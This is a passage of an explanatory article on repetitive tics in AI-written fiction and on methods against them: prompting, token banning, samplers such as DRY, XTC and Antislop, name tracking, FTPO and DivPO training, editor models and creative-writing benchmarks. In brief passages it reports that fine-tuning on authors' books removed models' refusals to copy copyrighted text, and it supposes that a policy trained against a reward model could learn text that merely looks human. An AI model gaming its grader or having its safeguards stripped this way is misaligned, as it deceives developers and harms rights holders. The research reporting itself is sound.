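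Anthropic has explained a different fault in more detail. Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, said in September 2026 that its writing had declined after Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he attributed the decline to more training in mathematics and code, and to a lot of practice in writing technical explanations for other AI models. A language model can process far more text at once than a person can, so prose that suits it is too dense for people. Kernion said that the more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward short, readable explanations to compensate.

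If Kernion is right, the rewards worked as intended but trained Claude to write for other models rather than for people. The density of the models' prose is well documented. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, including rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and clauses that omit "that", as in "the book the critic praised". The models differ noticeably, so some causes may be specific to each company. Kernion offers no measurements, and testing the explanation would require two versions of Claude that differ only in whether they were trained to write for other models.

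Kernion considers Opus 5.5 better balanced, though not better than Opus 4.6. An analysis by the marketing agency Graphite provides some evidence of improvement. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the agency compared articles by ten models with articles by people on 9,974 matched topics. By its measure, the difference between the model's word use and people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using the em dash, but it still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did.

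## Suppressing tics while the text is generated

Most people who notice a tic cannot retrain the model, but they can change the prompt or the way the program picks each token. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they take effect immediately and users can switch them off.

### Instructions

The simplest method is to add a line such as "Do not use the name Elara" to the prompt. It works with any chatbot, and OpenAI used it to stop Codex from mentioning goblins. Its weakness is that it puts the unwanted word in the text the model is continuing. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes the resulting "pink elephant problem", in which mentioning a topic makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the prompt forbids it.

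Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such instructions fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 2,500 prompts with one word each, for example by naming the capital of France. Rana calculated the probability *P*₀ that the model would give the expected word, then forbade the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. This formula fits the average failure rate:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

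The model uses the forbidden word about 5% of the time when *P*₀ is close to 0 and about 45% of the time when *P*₀ is close to 1.

The 5% is less impressive than it sounds, because an unlikely word would rarely have appeared anyway. Rana's figures imply that the instruction slightly raised the word's average probability across the 1,004 prompts with *P*₀ below 0.2. The probability hardly changed for most of these prompts, but in 62 of them it rose by an average of 41 percentage points and the forbidden word became the model's top answer. Across the 903 prompts with *P*₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of about 56 points.

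Rana also looked for the cause inside the model, which processes text in 28 layers. Rana copied the state of a late layer from a run without the instruction into a run with it. This raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points where the model had obeyed the instruction, but lowered it by up to 15 points where the model had disobeyed. In the cases where it disobeyed, the instruction itself seems to have pushed the model toward the word.

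If stories behave like these one-word answers, telling a model to avoid a tic should work best for a name that the model strongly favors when it introduces a heroine. A stock phrase is unlikely at any particular point in a story, so a prompt that lists hundreds of phrases to avoid could lead the model to use some that it would not have used otherwise.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar rebound in nearly all of the nine open models they tested, with GPT-OSS-20B as the main exception. Their main measure compares the forbidden word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability up to 1,024 tokens later. A word tends to be more likely soon after any mention of it, so the prohibition may not cause all of this rebound.

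### Banning tokens

Software that runs language models often lets users adjust the logit of any token. Subtracting 100 makes a token practically impossible, so the ban doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But the ban applies to individual tokens, while tics are words and phrases. Banning "catatonic" by its first token, "cat", also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Banning "voice barely above a whisper" in the same way would remove the word "voice".

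A few such losses may not matter, but a long banlist removes too much of the model's vocabulary. Paech and colleagues tested this on gemma-3-12b with lists of overused patterns, which they compiled using the over-representation ratio. They found token banning unusable at 2,000 patterns. At 8,000, the writing-quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

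### DRY and XTC

Two popular samplers need no banlist. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann invented both, and open-source programs such as llama.cpp include them.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is meant to stop loops, in which a model starts to repeat its own text word for word. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, explain the rule. Before each draw, the program checks whether the last few tokens have already appeared earlier in the same text. If they have, it lowers the logit *z* of the token *v* that came next on that occasion:

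$$z'(v) = z(v) - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

Here *n* is the length of the match, *L* is the shortest match that triggers a penalty, and λ and β set the strength. If λ is 1, β is 2 and *L* is 2, a match of two tokens lowers the logit by 1, which makes the token about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others. A match of five lowers it by 8, which makes the token about 3,000 times less likely. Matches stop at line breaks, quotation marks and similar characters, so that speakers' names and list markers can recur.

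In tests on three small models, the share of tokens that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5% with DRY. Human raters judged DRY better than ordinary sampling at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%.

XTC, or "Exclude Top Choices", sometimes removes the model's most likely next tokens. In *XTC* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues define it with two settings, a threshold τ and a probability ρ. When at least two tokens have a probability of τ or more, the sampler has a probability ρ of removing all of them except the least likely one.

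Suppose a model is about to name a heroine and gives Elara a probability of 50%, Mara 20% and Lena 12%, with the rest spread thinly over other names. With τ at 10%, XTC removes Elara and Mara, which raises Lena's probability from 12% to 12/30, or 40%. With ρ at 1, 40% of the stories would have a heroine named Lena. With ρ at 0.5, 26% would have a Lena and 25% an Elara. If Elara had started at 95%, no other name would have reached the threshold, and XTC would have done nothing.

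XTC makes answers to the same prompt more varied. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of texts, raters found the XTC version more creative 62.3% of the time and the ordinary version 21.0% of the time. XTC is less suitable for exact work, since the share of working code fell significantly once ρ exceeded 0.15.

Neither sampler can detect a habit that recurs only across separate texts. DRY checks for repetition within a single story, so it does not penalize "voice barely above a whisper" the first time the phrase appears in each of 1,000 stories. XTC uses only the probabilities at one position. It can remove a tic that is the top choice, but it also removes good top choices and leaves tics that rank lower. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that XTC cannot fix sameness that comes from overlapping training data or reward hacking.

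### The Antislop sampler

The sampler that Paech and colleagues developed gets its knowledge of other texts from a banlist. It also waits until a complete banned string has appeared, which avoids the problem with "catatonic". It works as follows:

1. The program stores each token it draws, along with the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. It regularly compares the new text with the banlist.
3. If it finds a complete banned string, it deletes everything back to and including the string's first token.
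4. It lowers that token's probability at that position and draws again with min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one.
5. If the draw produces the same token again, the program lets the string stand. Otherwise it could go back forever.

The reduction in step 4 is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At *s* = 1, the probability shrinks by a factor of ten billion, which is effectively a complete ban. Lower values allow a banned word when nothing else would fit.

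Suppose "tapestry" is on the banlist and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", which triggers the sampler. At that position "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely token, "Mural", had 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10⁻², or 0.0099. The min-p fraction is 0.1, so an alternative needs at least 0.00099. "Mural" falls below that threshold, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and stays in the essay.

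The result depends heavily on *s*. At *s* = 0.3, "Tapestry" would fall to 0.00099 and "Mural" would pass the threshold. The sampler would then choose "Mural" about a third of the time, and those essays would be about the wrong art form.

Paech and colleagues tested this trade-off by asking for short stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At *s* = 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrases when the prompt requested them and removed about 90% of them from ordinary stories. Removing all of them requires a stronger ban, which would also block the phrases when the prompt requests them.

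The banlist can also include the regular expressions that detect "not this but that", so the sampler can catch sentences like "It wasn't silence that met her there; it was the memory of sound", whatever the nouns are. The sampler recognizes the pattern only when it reaches "it was", so it has to go back to "wasn't" and rewrite most of the sentence. With these expressions, the small model qwen3-4b stopped using the pattern entirely. A soft ban might come closer to the human rate, which Boggia recommended as the target, but Paech and colleagues did not test one for this purpose.

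A model may also get around the list by slightly changing a banned word's spelling or using a related form of the word, as translation models reportedly did in earlier work.

### What the sampler achieved, and who judged it

On gemma-3-12b, the sampler removed every banned pattern with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries, and its stories scored slightly above the ordinary model's for writing quality. But generation slowed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so a story that used to take one minute would take about three minutes with the shorter list and 25 with the longer one. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few users need such long lists, and a better integrated version would waste less work.

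GPT-5 assigned the quality scores, and no human readers checked them. It scored each story on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. Five of these six criteria mainly detect broken text, so the scores are good evidence that token banning ruins prose and that the sampler does not, but poor evidence that the sampler improves it, especially since GPT-5 also gave high literary ratings to Heilig's nonsense.

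GPT-5 also read the stories one at a time, so it would have missed a new name that replaced Elara in all of them. The suppression rate would not show this either, because it counts only patterns on the banlist. The program can profile a model again after the first ban and add any new tics to the list, but in the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list, the number of additions is zero.

### How concentrated character names are

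Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied such replacements. They generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and model variants in English, Spanish, French and German. Each prompt gave the model five pictograms, as a picture or a list of words, to include in the story in order. The stories contain 57,878 characters with proper names.

The main measure, the Slop Ratio, needs no banlist. If name *i* belongs to *c*_i of the *N* named characters, then

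$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

This is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. Suppose ten characters include four called Elara, two called Leo and four with unique names. The sum is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14, and dividing it by 10 × 9 gives 15.6%.

Without countermeasures, the ratio averaged 7.3% over 19 models. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters. A model's most common name typically belonged to 21% of its characters, and its top five names to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest ratio, 18.8%, with 75 characters called Elias in about 200 stories. Across all models' English stories, 18% of named characters were called Elara. For comparison, Jacob, the most popular name in the US birth register for 2008, accounts for 0.7%.

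The favorite names vary by model and language. Elara, Elias and Leo are common in all four languages, but Gemma's English favorite, Tiber, doesn't appear in its Spanish or French stories. A banlist made for one language is therefore of limited use in another. Turning on a model's written reasoning did not make its names more varied, but giving it the pictograms as a picture did in four of five model families.

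### What replaces a banned name

In one condition, the prompt listed the model's 20 most common character names and forbade them. Those names almost disappeared, but others became common instead. Gemma had named 68 characters Tiber, and under the ban it named 44 Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Ministral's most common name changed from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6's changed from Elara to Zog. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

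They conclude that lists move the repetition elsewhere without removing it, but their averages don't fully support this. The list removed most of the repetition, cutting the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 1.6%. A bigger problem is that the models mostly avoided their usual names by inventing strange ones. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

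Llama 3.3 70B had the worst result. It normally named few characters, but with the list of forbidden names in its prompt, it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. Its Slop Ratio rose from 2.8% to 8.1%, perhaps because the list implied that characters should have names.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce the average Slop Ratio, which rose by 1.1 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The instruction that listed the unwanted names worked far better, although the pink elephant problem would suggest the opposite. The listed names were each model's favorites, and in Rana's experiment too, instructions had the most effect on words that the model already strongly preferred.

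### SlopTracker

A fixed list can't adapt to names such as Hemlock or Zorvath, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues built SlopTracker, which counts names across stories. They used it in a method they call speculative naming. The method doesn't need access to logits, so it works with commercial chatbots.

The model first writes a story with placeholders such as [CHAR_1] instead of names. In a second call, it proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. SlopTracker then gives each name *n* a score:

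$$s(n) = \max\big(B(n),\, R(n)\big)$$

Here *B*(*n*) is the name's share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories, which helps identify names the model already overuses, such as Elara. *R*(*n*) is the name's share in the current series of stories, which helps identify new favorites as they emerge. *R* is used only after the series has more than 50 named characters, because shares based on a few names would be unreliable.

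The program adds up the scores in each set to get *s*_i and chooses set *i* with a probability proportional to

$$\hat p_i \, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where *p̂*_i is the probability that the model stated and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the model gives a set with Elara in it a probability of 0.5, and the set's score is 0.20. Another set has a probability of 0.2 and a score of 0.01. With λ at 10, their weights are 0.068 and 0.181, so the program picks the fresher set over the Elara set by nearly three to one. It then fills in the placeholders and updates the count.

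A strict version rejects every set containing a name that scores 2% or more, then picks the remaining set with the highest stated probability. If every set is rejected, it picks the one with the lowest total score.

The table compares the methods. A name counts as "new" if fewer than 2% of the characters in the model's ordinary stories had it. The reviewer is a second step that checks the names against a database and asks for changes when a name has come up too often.

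| Method | Share of the most common name | Chance that two characters share a new name | English names found in the US register |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 0.5% | 45.6% |
| List of 20 forbidden names | 7.9% | 1.4% | 20.2% |
| Placeholders, with names added in a second call | 10.2% | 1.1% | 39.1% |
| Reviewer with a database | 5.0% | 0.8% | 37.7% |
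| SlopTracker, strict version | 2.6% | 0.4% | 43.7% |

The strict version lowered the average Slop Ratio from 7.3% to 0.4% and kept the names fairly natural. Most of that reduction came from the placeholders and five candidate sets, which lowered the ratio to 0.8% even with the tracker's penalty switched off (λ = 0). The tracker's contribution is clearest over a long series of stories. Without the penalty, Elara remained the top name through all 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of characters, but it soon lost that position when the penalty was on.

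The strict version also produced names that repeated a first name with different surnames. Gemini's three most common were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the main measure counts as three different names, though a reader would surely notice the repetition. About 40% of the names chosen with speculative naming had more than one part, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names, the strict version and the reviewer were nearly tied, with ratios of 1.00% and 1.08%.

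Speculative naming uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally, and the reviewer uses 2.8 times as many on average. There is little evidence on whether readers like the results. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each. They found the strict version's names more natural than those in ordinary stories in six pairs and less natural in two, with four ties. They found the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten pairs where a majority had a preference, but both this result and the one for names could easily be due to chance.

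### Openings and plots

When the prompt asked one model to avoid clichéd names, the share of its stories with the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8%. The instruction didn't mention openings, so the literal pink elephant problem can't explain the increase. The model may have responded to the same vague request with the same idea of an original beginning each time.

The increase may also be partly chance. The percentages match 26 and 43 stories out of 80, roughly the number of English stories per model and method. If the instruction had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time in any one comparison. But the study covers 20 models and four languages, and this case is an extreme one. The increase is better evidence that the instruction doesn't reliably help than that it usually does harm.

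Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that SlopTracker could also count openings, stock phrases and metaphors, but they haven't tried it. A program can swap names without changing the rest of the story, but replacing a phrase usually means rewriting the sentence, and changing a plot is harder still. When the researchers left out the pictograms, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the anti-cliché instruction only lowered it to 0.309.

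## Training tics out of a model

The Antislop sampler slows generation because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and so has to correct the same tics in every story. Training could change those probabilities once, but it is risky because a tic is often the model's most probable continuation. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 90% after the word "Princess". Cutting that to 10% divides its odds by 81, which requires lowering its logit by about 4.4 relative to the alternatives. The same parameters produce the logits for every other token in every other text, so such a large change can also damage unrelated sentences.

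### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to limit this damage. It trains on one token at a time, using examples from the Antislop sampler. Whenever the sampler deletes a banned string, the program saves the text up to that point, the token that began the string, and the plausible alternatives. In one example, the text ends "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

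The loss, which training tries to lower, has three parts. The preference term pushes each chosen token *c* to lead the rejected token *r* by a margin *m*. If *y* is a token's logit and Δ_c = *y*_c − *y*_r is the lead, then

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

The weight *w*_c is 1 while the chosen token is behind, shrinks as the token's lead grows, and reaches 0 when the lead equals the margin, at which point the token no longer contributes to this term.

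The other two terms tie the logits to their values before training, *y*^ref. A loose tether applies to the set *T* of chosen and rejected tokens, and a tight one to the set *N* of all other tokens in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y_j - y_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

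The loose tether does not penalize changes smaller than τ. The total loss is *L*_pref plus the two tethers, each multiplied by a constant. In the published settings, *m* is 2, τ is 0.5, and the constants are 0.05 for the loose tether and 0.4 for the tight one.

The invented logits below show how this works with two chosen tokens.

| Token | Logit before training | Logit partway through | Lead over "Elara" before | Lead partway through |
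|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 10 | 7 | | |
| Nadia | 8 | 9 | −2 | 2 |
| Freya | 7 | 8 | −3 | 1 |

Before training, both chosen tokens have full weight, and the preference term is the average of 4.02 and 5.01, or 4.51. Partway through, "Nadia" has reached the margin and no longer contributes, while "Freya" still contributes 1.31. The loose tether adds 0.05 × 2.25, or 0.11. If no other logits have moved, the total loss has fallen from 4.51 to about 1.43.

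Moving every chosen and rejected logit by 1 would add 0.0125 to the loss, while moving all the other logits by 1 would add 0.4, so the tether on the other logits is 32 times as strong. But that tether is averaged over the whole vocabulary. With 200,000 tokens, raising the logit of one other name by 1 would add almost nothing to the loss, so the tether prevents a general drift but not the rise of a single new favorite name.

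The preference term also leaves the chosen tokens unequally likely. If these three names were the only candidates, "Elara" would fall from 84% to 9%, but "Nadia" would rise from 11% to 67%.

### FTPO and DPO compared

Paech and colleagues also ran DPO on final-token pairs from the same data. The table gives results for gemma-3-12b with banlists of three lengths. GPT-5 graded writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded long stories of about 30,000 tokens, where repetition is easier to see. Vocabulary variety is relative to the original model.

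| Model | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

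FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and did far less harm. The machine-assigned quality scores have the same weakness as in the sampler's tests, but the damage from DPO is believable because the number of distinct words fell along with the scores.

The formulas suggest why DPO does more damage. For a pair of single tokens, DPO's loss depends on how much the chosen token's lead has grown since training began. With β at 0.1, the value in these tests, DPO would still push "Nadia" upward at 80% of the initial strength after the token's lead had grown by 4, where FTPO stops.

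A higher β makes DPO stop pushing sooner. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with β at 1.0 lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. DPO also doesn't account for how far ahead a token starts. If "Elara" starts with a lead of 6, DPO with a high β may nearly stop pushing before any alternative overtakes it, whereas FTPO continues until the alternatives lead.

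The main comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because both methods trained until the chosen token beat the rejected one in 85% of examples, and DPO's quality began to fall sharply at around 40%. The test with β at 1.0 is fairer, and FTPO still removed clearly more tics than DPO.

This result depends on FTPO's safeguards. Paech and colleagues changed some of them and retrained gemma-3-12b, this time aiming for the chosen token to win in 95% of the examples.

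| Setting | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed | Average change in the rejected token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | −3.9 |
| No effective margin cut-off | 19.6 | 98.2% | −7.0 |
| No loose tether | 39.7 | 94.5% | −8.3 |
| Loose tether eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | −1.5 |

Raising the margin from 2 to 16 disabled the cut-off, since each chosen token then had to become almost nine million times as likely as the rejected one. The output degenerated into single repeated words. The strong tether kept the prose intact but left nearly half of the banned patterns in place.

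The method worked about as well on Mistral Small, where it removed 89% of a list of 1,000 patterns and quality rose slightly. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile and tended to become repetitive during preference training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its final layer, which converts the model's internal state into logits. This removed 66% of the patterns, and quality fell from 64.3 to 63.2.

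### What remains after the listed strings are gone

As with the sampler, these suppression rates can't show whether new tics replaced the old ones. Paech and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the model's wording changed more broadly. When they grouped models and human authors by their most overused words and phrases, the FTPO version of gemma-3-12b was closer to the human authors than any other model was. However, that comparison uses the ranking of the words and phrases, not how heavily the model overuses them.

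Mozo Quesada and colleagues included an FTPO-trained version of the larger Gemma 3 27B in their study of character names. The chance that two characters shared a name was 4.4% for the FTPO version, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary one. The number of characters named Elara fell from 42 to at most 15, but the number named Tiber fell only from 68 to 47, and the number named Elias only from 20 to 18.

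They interpret this as another case of the balloon effect, but the published counts mostly show that names the model already favored remained common. Flora, with a count of 15, is the only new name in the top three. The effect is much clearer when the prompt also forbids the model's 20 most common names, in which case the FTPO version named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

The training also halved the concentration of stock sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish one unchanged. So FTPO can affect more than names, but its effect may not carry over to another language. The prompts used to build the banlist also matter. Tiber may have survived because it appears often in stories based on pictograms but seldom in answers to Reddit prompts, although the study did not test this.

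Hamilton and Mimno offer a clue to the source of the listed names. Of 20,000 stories by four current models, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "librarian". These words are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data but occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. Even in post-training data, stories containing these words are rare compared with stories about copyrighted characters or adult themes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted 3,053 of them in one open model's post-training data.

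A small set of examples may therefore have taught models to prefer a whole kind of story. Lowering the logit of "Elara" after "Princess" does not reduce mentions of lighthouses or clockmakers unless those words are also on the list. Retraining a model without those 3,053 stories would test the cause more directly and might also reduce the tics more effectively.

### Preferring the rarer good answer

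Another approach keeps the preference training but changes which answers it compares. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, proposed a method called DivPO. The model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would usually pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO first forms a good set *Y*_c and a poor set *Y*_r, consisting of the answers within a chosen percentage ρ of the top and the bottom of the score range. It then selects

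$$y_c = \arg\max_{y \in Y_c} D(y), \qquad y_r = \arg\min_{y \in Y_r} D(y)$$

where *D* measures how unusual an answer is. One option is *D*(*y*) = −log π(*y*), which is high when the model considers the answer improbable. The method therefore teaches the model to prefer the rarest good answer to the most typical poor one.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%. The good set contains two stories about Elara, with scores of 10 and 9, and one about Ruth, with a score of 7.5. The poor set contains two stories about Elara, with scores of 3 and 2, and one about Marguerite, with a score of 0. DPO would favor a story about Elara over the one about Marguerite. If the stories about Elara are the more typical ones, DivPO would instead favor the story about Ruth over one about Elara. DivPO thus prevents a small lead in the grader's score from determining which story the model learns to repeat,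 and it doesn't require a banlist.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested this by asking a small Llama model for 10,000 random people, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. The reward checked only whether the answer had the right format. After DPO with fresh answers at each step, 11.6% of the first names in valid answers were distinct, compared with 52.0% after DivPO. The original model's 30.5% is not quite comparable, because fewer than half of its answers were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The original model produced about 1,390 different first names, the DPO version 1,160 and the DivPO version 5,190.

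DPO reduced the variety of names although the reward had nothing to do with names. This supports the idea that training can narrow a model's choices even when the grader has no bias toward particular ones. The results don't show how natural DivPO's 5,190 names were, and models that avoid their usual names often invent strange ones.

DivPO's main result for stories is a 74.6% increase in diversity over DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward model score. The increase was measured on lists of five words that could be used in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO version contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times and "global" 10 times. DivPO's 16 lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

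Some of DivPO's words are ornate, however, including "omniscient", "maelstrom", "fathomless", "perspicacious" and "ennui". Rare words are often ornate, and a reward model that scores ornate writing highly would let them into the good set. Training for rarity could then make a model's prose less repetitive but more purple, and counting distinct words would not detect the change.

To get full stories, the researchers gave the word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. With ρ at 30%, the stories based on DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. Because the model that wrote them had no diversity training, the experiment shows that more varied word lists lead to somewhat more varied stories, but not that DivPO changes how a model writes at length.

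Later work has mainly refined the idea of diversity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list several successors. One, from 2025, corrects for the bias of common diversity measures toward short texts, and another adds novelty and surprise to DPO. A 2026 method maximizes variety while keeping quality above a set minimum.

### Learning from editors' corrections

Professional editors can identify faults that a banlist or a measure of rarity would miss. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their reward model on professional writers' edits, about eight per paragraph, and used the same edits to train GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as editors. Each model learned to mark weak passages in a draft, propose a replacement for each, and insert it.

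To test this, they had the models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The trained editor produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model discarded any that scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring revision, without any further editing. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random revision 2.09 and the highest-scoring revision 1.58, where 1 is best.

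About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from choosing the best revision, and only a quarter from revising. Even that quarter may overstate the benefit of revising, since the random revision had already passed the reward model's filter. Individual experts agreed with the reward model's ranking 80% of the time when two scores differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when they differed by half a point or less.

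This method targets clichés, redundant explanation and ornament, including phrases too new to be on any list. The original model still writes the tics, so the editor has to remove them afterwards. An editor correcting a single paragraph also has no reason to replace the name Elara.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used the reward model only to select revisions, not to train a model with reinforcement learning. Selecting from 20 candidates exploits a grader's errors much less than thousands of training updates would. Because this reward model may partly detect machine prose rather than bad prose, a policy trained against it could learn to produce text that looks human-written but is no better. The researchers concluded that their edited texts were still far below expert quality.

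### Training on a single author's books

Training a model to imitate one author brought much larger gains with expert readers. In the study that compared creative-writing graduates with three chatbots, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. Each model then learned to write the original excerpts from their descriptions. The researchers kept the passages used for the later comparison out of the training data.

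The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage over the human imitation, calculated from the published odds ratios. The figures before fine-tuning cover three models and 50 authors, while the figures after fine-tuning cover only GPT-4o and the 30 living authors.

| Readers and question | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
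| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Both groups now preferred the model's prose, and the experts' opinion changed more. In interviews for the companion study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, many of the expert writers said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing. The median cost was $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on.

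After fine-tuning, most of the usual signs of chatbot prose were gone. Detection software flagged 97% of the passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Clichés had explained 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike, but afterwards they explained only 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. Supervised fine-tuning had narrowed OLMo 3's prose, but here, training GPT-4o on one author's books moved it away from the assistant's style without a banlist or a grader.

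It is less clear that fine-tuning removed repetition. Each of the 30 models contributed a single passage of up to 450 words, so readers could not have noticed a phrase that one model uses in every story. The prompts also described the characters and events in detail, which left the models little chance to choose a stock name or a tidy ending. The result therefore applies to prose style rather than plots. A model trained on one novelist may also pick up that novelist's habits, and someone who read a thousand of its stories would probably notice them.

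Fine-tuning on books can also undo parts of post-training that developers want to keep. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. After fine-tuning on authors' works, the models could reproduce text word for word from books held out of the fine-tuning data. Chakrabarty and colleagues had found no verbatim copying in their own passages, but those passages were short, and the prompts asked for imitation.

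## Creative-writing benchmarks and their defences against stylistic gaming

Most evidence that training methods improve models' fiction comes from language-model judges, and several studies used the same benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing. Samuel Paech, who also led the work on the Antislop sampler, created the benchmark and published its code. Testing a model on it costs about $10, according to a Japanese guide, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, so developers can afford to run it after every change. The judge's preferences could therefore shape how models write even if nobody uses its scores as rewards.

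### How EQ-Bench rates a model

In the current version, version 3, a model answers each of 32 prompts three times. Paech replaced version 2 because its judge could no longer tell the best models apart. The new prompts cover things that models do badly, such as humor, romance, physical layouts and unusual first-person narrators.

A judge first reads each story alone and scores it on 22 criteria, for a rubric score from 0 to 100. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the judge as Claude Sonnet 4. Scores for single stories tend to bunch at the top. Tutone and colleagues found this even with a judge they had told to be objective and justify each score.

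EQ-Bench therefore ranks models by comparing stories in pairs. The rubric score sets a model's first rating, and the program then matches the model with others of similar rating. For each of nine criteria, the judge names the better story and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. Glicko, a relative of the Elo system in chess, turns the results into ratings, with more weight for larger margins. In the Elo system, the ratings *R* predict how often one player beats another:

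$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A lead of 174 points corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 1, or a win rate of about 73%.

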